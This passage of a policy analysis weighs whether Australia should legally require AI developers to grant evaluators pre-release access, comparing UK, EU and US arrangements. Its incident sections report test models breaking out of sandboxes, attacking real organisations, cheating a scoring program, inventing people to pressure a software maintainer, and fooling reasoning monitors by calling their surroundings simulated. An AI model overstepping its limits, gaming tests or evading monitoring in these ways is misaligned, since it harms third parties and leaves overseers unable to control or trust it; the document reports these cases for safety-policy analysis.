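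Evaluators cannot answer some questions by testing the model alone. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and told METR about internal incidents. But it added that a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

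Access to documents and staff is therefore a different kind of access, which a developer might grant or refuse regardless of what it decides about the weights. Charnock and colleagues treat information, access to the model, and time as three separate things. Time is often short. They note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already built but can hardly design new ones to follow up on what it finds.

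The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and information to fill this gap. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update to an existing model. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. They would consider white-box access and comprehensive information where, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. Australia now faces the same problem, and its duty would need similar levels.

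Deeper access creates risks for developers. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or, in an extreme case, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyber-attack. Even next-word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They wrote in January 2026 and focused on what people might do with the access. By the end of July, models under test had caused considerable damage that no evaluator intended.

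### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked, which would make the attack an attempt to cheat on the test.

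The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and reported them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

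All four incidents began as capture-the-flag challenges that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. According to the instructions given to Claude, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.
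- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

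Anthropic at first managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since it had told Claude that everything it met was part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself the first time, continued attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. Its own pre-release testing had not shown any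 sign of misbehaviour this serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasizes the contractor's role more, and describes the incidents as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". The contractor's environment did make them possible, but AISI had a similar incident in late July 2026 in a test that was deliberately connected to the internet.

While AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge,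 and later agents found and used its accounts.

AISI stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It found no resulting real-world harm. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs. Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

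The conditions that make a capability test informative also make it risky. The evaluator removes the filters, provides hacking tools, sets a very hard task and repeats it many times, so even rare behaviour is likely to turn up. Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default the test environment should have no internet connection, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and should confirm that the task is solvable. Prompts should give the model limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements that might turn out to be false. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

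These precautions are sensible but have limits. Sealing off the internet makes a test less realistic, since a human attacker would have it. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated so often that the monitors treated this as true.

Evaluators may already have lost some access because of the incidents. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models, and later kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The reason is not publicly known, and AISI's incident is only one possible explanation. A developer under the Australian duty could cite the same incidents to demand proof that an evaluator's facilities are secure before granting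 access. The demand would be reasonable, because if the law required access for evaluators who could not contain a model like the one behind the Medicare breach, the next such breach might start in an evaluator's laboratory. But the developer could also use the demand to delay a test it did not want.

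## The case for a legal power to test models before release

Anthropic broke no law when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, because AISI had no legal right to access the model. The simplest argument for putting access into law is that an evaluator who relies on a developer's consent can lose it at any time, perhaps most easily when the developer has something to worry about.

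### Access that depends on goodwill

The UK has the longest experience of asking developers for access. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. By mid-2024, a committee of MPs had reported that the new institute had been unable to get some of those models. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

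Access improved after that. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, but warns that AISI's way of working is under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

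A developer can give outside testers only a few days with a model, or only the public version, and still say that outsiders examined it. These limits draw less attention than an outright refusal, which makes the news.

Competition puts pressure on even a company that believes in testing to move quickly. On 30 November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was recommending 60 to 90 days. A company that waits three months while its rivals don't wait at all may lose customers to them. If a law bound every developer equally, most of that disadvantage would disappear. The same reasoning applies to giving evaluators enough time.

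### Choosing one's own examiner

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on tests that companies run or on vendors that companies select. AISI is an exception because it is neither a company nor a vendor, but it too can only test what a developer agrees to send. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

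Amodei has conceded part of the point. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treated the line as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

Even if everyone involved is honest, a developer choosing among five competent evaluators can pick the one whose methods are least likely to find its model's particular weakness, and may do so without fully intending to.

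New South Wales faced a similar problem with apartment buildings. For years, property developers could appoint and pay the private certifiers who checked their work. Residents had to leave Opal Tower in 2018 and Mascot Towers in 2019 after cracks appeared. Private certifiers still do most of the checking, but a 2020 state law also lets government officials, whom developers do not choose, inspect apartment buildings. If the officials find serious defects, they can block the certificate required before people move in, which can stop sales from going ahead as planned.

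### A result that someone can act on

The power to block a model's release matters as much as the power to inspect the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the companies' recent promises to let evaluators work inside them, but warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is an evaluator that hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in evaluators having more influence. Its warning is still correct, because a developer can read an alarming report and release the model on schedule anyway.

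When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get the copies back. A regulator that learns of a problem a week after release can do very little about it. The case for acting before release is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can add filters or switch the model off.

### What the British committee found

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, brought these arguments together. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why they had left over safety. The MPs then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard last from AISI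 and senior officials. They agreed their report on 10 November, the day Albanese announced Australia's six duties, and published it on 18 November.

The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Four bear directly on testing before release:

- The government has no statutory power to get access to a model.
- Nobody independent has to verify what a developer claims about safety.
- A developer need not produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.
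- The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Closing only one of these gaps would not achieve much. Officials who had access to a model but no power to halt its release could find a danger and be unable to act on it. If they could halt the release but had no access to the model, they would have to rely on the developer's evidence to decide. Requiring developers to provide evidence before release would shift some of the work to those who know the model best, but someone else would still have to check that evidence.

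The UK also has no definition of the harms and risks it is prepared to accept. Without one, an official who wanted to stop a release would have to rely largely on personal judgement, which the developer's lawyers could challenge.

The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. That implies separating testing from enforcement, as Australia plans to do with its Institute and its regulator. Engineers may also talk more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer.

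Ministers adopted parts of the committee's report but rejected its central proposal. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the principles the Prime Minister set out on 30 November included many from the report. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). For now, this leaves Britain's government testers, perhaps the most experienced in any country, without a legal right to test. Reynolds argued that the US and China do most of the frontier development, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law.

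### The power the European Union already has

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a right of access backed by fines. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A case would go roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information, under Article 91.
2. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consult a board of member states first.
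3. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. The developer has no say in the choice.
4. The Commission can demand access through an API (the interface that programmers use to reach a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may talk to the developer before making it.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 also allows it to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

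A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. That is a much stronger deterrent than a fixed sum, though Toby Walsh's doubts about fining such wealthy companies might still apply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the AI Office has demanded access to any model yet. Even if it has, four months is too short a time to judge how well the power works or how hard companies will fight it in court.

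The EU's compulsory power is also weaker before a model's release than after it, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The AI Office might well argue that it can still examine a finished model shortly before launch, but a developer could reasonably dispute this.

The code of practice fills some of this gap. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. They also promise to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safety measures. But the developer appoints the pre-release evaluator, so the code does little to solve the problem of developers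 choosing their own examiners.

The code is formally voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, though the Commission has approved it. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Signatories will probably face fewer demands under Article 92 than companies that don't sign. This gives developers a reason to sign, and it means European testing before release will rest largely on promises, with the legal power available if those promises fail.

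### What Amodei proposes

Amodei wants a law that goes further than the EU's in some respects. In June he argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough. He wrote that frontier models should have to pass rigorous tests, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He asked for less on the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from the same month, would have developers "engage" at least one qualified independent evaluator, so developers would hire their own evaluators.

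By November, Amodei was asking for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development as a whole. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes the testing proposal in more detail. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cyber-attacks, loss of control and national security. The government could then block a model's release or a training run inside the company. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

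The power over training is the most radical part. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks this power and the limits on pace together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even if no danger were imminent. The EU's list doesn't include such a power. The power would cover models that only the company uses, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

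According to Parekh, Amodei means the principles for governments outside the US too, so Australia can treat them as advice from a company it intends to regulate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is vaguer, asking governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can carry out pre-deployment evaluations. It is easier to support a well-funded public tester than one that can block a release, and Parekh notes that the essay OpenAI's leaders published on 30 November named no government role and no means of enforcement.

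American states have so far legislated mainly for disclosure. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 and New York's similar law already require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results and a safety framework. Compulsory independent evaluation would go beyond both laws. The Californian law requires a large developer to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the developer may truthfully report that none did. Journalists and customers can ask about that disclosure, but the law doesn't give evaluators a right of access to the model.

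### Delay, secrets and capture

Testing takes time, and developers now release models every few months. Since January 2026, Australian law has required companies to notify the competition regulator of large mergers before completing them, and the regulator has 30 business days for its first review. A similar period for AI models would allow a serious evaluation, but a six-week delay could also do harm. If Australia alone delayed release, criminals abroad could have a powerful hacking model while Australian banks and hospitals were still unable to use it to find their own weaknesses.

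This is a good argument against holding back every model by default. It is weaker against a right of access during the developer's own final tests, or a power to hold back a model only when an evaluator has found something serious. A delay of a few weeks may also be useful. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those figures come from the company, and training is a different stage from release.

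Developers also worry about protecting their secrets, and a legal power would make it harder for them to insist on their own terms. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges the Commission and everyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Testing through an API also helps, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. The Australian government would have to persuade developers to trust it with unreleased models, since one such model has already broken into a server at Services Australia. It could reasonably accept strict security rules in exchange for access, provided that the regulator decides when an evaluator has met them.

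David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing a large company of seeking rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, and presents them as one chief executive's wish to have his rules imposed on all his competitors.

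Anthropic clearly has an interest here. It went public in November, and a reputation for safety helps it sell. But some details of the plan fit the charge of self-interest poorly. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for one weak national law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei instead argues that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law "should not protect AI companies from liability". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both passages with approval, although Mowshowitz does not admire the company's overall strategy and considers even the best current safety practice "woefully inadequate".

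Sacks's objection is strongest against the near-licence to train, because the incumbents already have frontier models and a newcomer would need an official's permission to catch up. A right to test finished models would be a much smaller barrier to newcomers, particularly if it covers only the handful of companies at the frontier and the government pays the evaluators. Capture could also happen less obviously, if the regulator hired most of its experts from the companies and absorbed their view of which risks matter. Publishing the test methods and using evaluators from more than one place would partly protect against this.

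The hardest objection for Australia is the one Reynolds raised in Britain, that a government can only compel a foreign company that wants something from it, usually access to customers. Australia has about 28 million people, compared with about 450 million in the EU. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week, in protest at a law that would make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. The block won concessions but did not stop the law, and publishers did receive money. An AI company might similarly consider withholding its products from Australia if the government demanded its unreleased models, which it would probably value more than links to news.

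The companies least open to this kind of pressure may also be the ones that worry evaluators most. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models that are hard to control once released. An Australian penalty would mean little to a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in the country. A statutory power would bind the companies that already cooperate to some extent, but might miss others entirely. It would still improve on a system in which even companies within Australia's reach can refuse testing, though by less than supporters sometimes suggest.

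### What Australia's duty would need

Set against these models, the November announcement covers the first step and little of what follows.

| Power | Who has it or wants it | Australia's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Get access, with a penalty for refusing | The EU has it; the British committee wants it | Included in outline, through the duty to "allow" evaluation |
| Choose the evaluator | The EU has it; Amodei would leave testing to agencies or testers they license | Not stated |
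| Demand internal documents | The EU has it | Not stated; developers would publish their frameworks |
| Require evidence of safety before release | The British committee wants it; signatories of the EU code promise outside tests | Not mentioned |
| Hold back or withdraw a model | The EU can restrict or recall one; the British committee and Amodei want a power to block | Not mentioned |
| Block a training run | Amodei wants it | Not mentioned |

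The duty could hardly work without the first three powers. Including them in the bill should not be especially controversial, because investigators in other fields have similar powers and the largest AI companies are already subject to them in Europe.

Whether to let the regulator hold back a model is a bigger decision. The Regulatory Powers Act 2014 contains standard enforcement tools, including court injunctions, that Parliament can apply to a new law by referring to them. The new regulator might therefore be able to get an injunction to stop a company that was breaking the rules. But an alarming test result would not in itself breach any of the six duties, so the regulator would have to rely on the second duty and persuade a judge in the days before a launch. If the government wants evaluations to affect releases, it would do better to legislate for a short hold that the regulator can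 impose on stated grounds and the developer can appeal.

Australia mostly cannot block training runs, because they happen in other countries. The exception would be a company that trained its models in Australian data centres, where the joint committee has already suggested attaching conditions.

Holding back a dangerous model's release would keep it out of products sold in Australia, but this would only partly protect Australians. The same model could be on sale in Singapore or California, where anyone could use it to attack an Australian network. Early access would also give the regulator advance warning. If the regulator learned a month ahead that a model could take over a weakly defended company's network, the Australian Signals Directorate would have time to warn vulnerable companies.

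## The case for voluntary access and testing shared between countries

Australia could also get early warning of a dangerous model from the British or American government. Both already test models before release, and neither has passed a law requiring developers to cooperate. The case for the voluntary route is that Australia would learn more, at lower cost, by joining this work than by requiring developers to give it access to their models.

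### Partners and enforcers

Officials can use a legal power to demand a document, but only if they know enough to ask for it. An engineer might suggest looking at an odd training run from last month that no official would have known to ask about. Engineers will be less forthcoming if anything they say could be used in a penalty case, and the company's lawyers will probably want to sit in on the conversation.

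The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran into this problem in 1975, when it invited pilots to report near misses and mistakes. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the next year and still collects them. The FAA kept enforcing its rules throughout, so the example supports separating testers from the regulator, as Australia may do, more than it supports having no regulator.

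The best evidence from AI is OpenAI's account of work on ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and act for its user. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over its session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. It also gave the UK's AISI unpublished details of the product's safeguards against biological misuse, and let AISI's testers read the safety monitor's reasoning so that they could find gaps faster. An enforcer might have waited months for such material while lawyers argued over the scope of the request. However, OpenAI chose to publicise this collaboration, and companies are less likely to publicise those that go badly.

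Skilled testers are also scarce. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Even AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If ten governments each demanded a week with a new model, its developer would have to delay the release or give each of them less time.

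A model that can take over a test network in London can do the same in Canberra, so a mid-sized country gains little by repeating the test. Repetition does have some value. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and a second team might have scored it differently or caught a mistake. But Australia would usually do better to assign its few specialists to tests nobody else has tried.

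The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government with the power to vet models could use it to extract concessions from companies, for example by asking one why its model disagrees with official policy. The institute believes the American government can get what it needs from CAISI's voluntary tests. This risk exists wherever officials can block a release, but Australia's duty, as announced, would not give them that power.

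### How the British and American institutes get access

AISI relies on agreements that a developer can leave. In 2025 the British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which record each side's intentions but are not legally binding. No rule fixes how early AISI gets a model or how long it may keep it. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and it still gets some of the most important ones. A government spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026 (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

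OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still-unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. That figure does not show that CAISI has tested more models than AISI, because an institute can evaluate one model several times.

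Developers frequently give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Specialists from other parts of the American government can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified facilities. This helps considerably when the subject is nuclear weapons or the government's own hacking methods, because testers can compare the model's answers with secret information. The results then become secret too, which is a drawback for everyone else.

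AISI has published fairly detailed reports on several American models, though it often leaves out the terms of its access. CAISI's fullest public evaluations have been of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could download without needing permission. A country that wanted CAISI's findings on an unreleased American model would have to get them privately.

### Washington's "voluntary" framework

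On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before general release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the arrangement gives the US government access before every other partner.

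The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The Commerce Department then used the export control statute, which limits what Americans may supply to foreigners.

- **12 June.** The department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. It cited reports that users could override those safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreigners working for American companies. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.
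- **26 June.** Anthropic said the government had let it reopen Mythos 5 to a selected group of companies and agencies, all American. On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, and said the government had asked it to.
- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.
- **8 July.** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.
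- **Early August.** The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. Although no single step amounts to licensing, once the Commerce Department had forced one company's models off the market, the next company to receive a request could hardly treat it as optional. Officials now in effect decide what requirements a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike. Conner accepts some restrictions on models, and wants Congress to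 create a temporary power to impose them, with disclosure and access to the courts.

The argument also has support on the right. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". However, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch and got its broad release within two weeks, and a developer that ignored a request would not be breaking any licensing rule. "Licensing" is therefore legally inaccurate, but it fairly describes the pressure on companies. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria, but here even the benchmarks for deciding which models the framework covers will be classified, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. It suggests a public threshold so that developers at least know whether their models are covered.

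This weakens the American record as evidence for voluntary access. Before June 2026, a developer that gave CAISI an unreleased model probably did so out of goodwill or to stay on good terms with officials. Since then, developers may also have wanted to avoid the treatment Anthropic got. Australia cannot make a similar threat because it has no export controls over software that a Californian company runs in California.

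### How the UK lost its place in the queue

Three weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the government could ask this "because they're American companies" and reports that it wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment, but the request is a more likely reason for leaving AISI out than the institute's testing accident in July.

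The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

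Both sides of the argument about legal powers can cite this episode. AISI lost access because it had no legal right to it, the weakness the British committee later identified. But a British statute might not have helped much, because Anthropic would have had to choose between a British order and a request from the US government, which had shut down Anthropic's two best models in June. Diplomacy restored access in a few weeks, and a court case would probably have taken longer.

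The EU's opportunity for access was even shorter. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended the offer within days. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing for American readiness and weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. This seems right for testing, although the White House had a reasonable concern about the first few weeks after a powerful hacking model is developed, when most American networks are not yet prepared for it.

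Researchers at the University of Surrey concluded that mid-sized countries should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. That is sensible advice for Australia, which can draw on its old alliance with the US. Australia also has less to offer than the UK, whose testers had found flaws that American companies wanted to know about.

### The international network

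Australia already belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testers. The other nine members are Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's change of name as a renewed focus on the science behind evaluation. The UK coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

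Members have run three joint testing exercises:

1. In November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. They learned that small differences in how each institute ran the same test could change the result.
2. In February 2025 they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. AI systems that the testers used to grade the answers also varied in reliability, so human reviewers were still necessary.
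3. In the exercise published in July 2025 they tested agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. They concentrated on how to test agents at all, and paid less attention to how any particular model did.

Australia took part in the second and third exercises. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits researchers from Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, with some of the expertise for the language tests. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the work on agents, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Members divided up the tasks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber-security tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercises took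 place before the government announced the Australian Institute, so Australia already had some people with relevant expertise by then.

The exercises are good training and make it easier for countries to trust each other's results, but they are much less useful as a source of warnings. None of them tested a secret model before its launch. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is also missing from the Australian department's and AISI's lists of participants in the second and third exercises. CAISI hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego in December 2025, but NIST (2026) said CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

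Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, improve elicitation and record what happened, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Australia could adopt it in its own standards with few changes. Developers would then not have to prepare for a separate Australian method, and the regulator could point to the shared guidance if a company objected that an evaluator's methods were unusual.

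Membership does not entitle Australia to see what AISI or CAISI finds in an unreleased model, so Australia needs separate agreements for that. In 2026, before the Medicare breach, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government, agreeing to share findings on new capabilities and risks with the Australian Institute and take part in joint evaluations. The memorandum is a useful start, but such agreements are not usually enforceable, and the White House could presumably ask Anthropic to put Australia behind the US government in the queue too.

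The Australian Signals Directorate has another channel in the Five Eyes partnership, through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share intelligence. It could receive classified test results that way, then warn hospitals and banks about a kind of attack without naming the model. But the country that supplies intelligence normally controls who else may see it, so the Australian regulator might be unable to cite the results to a company or a court.

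### What the companies want

The developers' proposals for American law are the clearest indication of what they might accept in Australia. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* endorses "independent oversight" and says that private companies should not decide alone how society manages frontier risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, the plan would make a stronger CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and replace state laws with a national one. OpenAI evidently wants to deal with one expert tester and one set of rules, so it would probably prefer an Australian duty that it can satisfy with CAISI's results and resist one that requires new tests in Canberra. Anthropic's June framework, which would have developers engage their own evaluators, suggests a similar preference for avoiding repeated work.

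This preference is partly self-interested, but there are also good practical reasons for it. Every additional evaluator needs computing time, engineering support and secure access to the model, and is another possible source of a leak.

Australian businesses have a different interest, since most of them buy frontier models and want them promptly. In July, four months before the government announced the duty, *Australia backs new AI office as tech leaders urge standards* (Tarre, 2026) reported technology leaders' view that standards and security would decide whether the gains from AI outweighed the risks. That shows some support for rules, but not whether these leaders would accept a later Australian launch to allow time for testing. A business that buys AI tools might well support the duty if test results from other countries could satisfy it, and oppose it otherwise.

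### Three ways to use other countries' work

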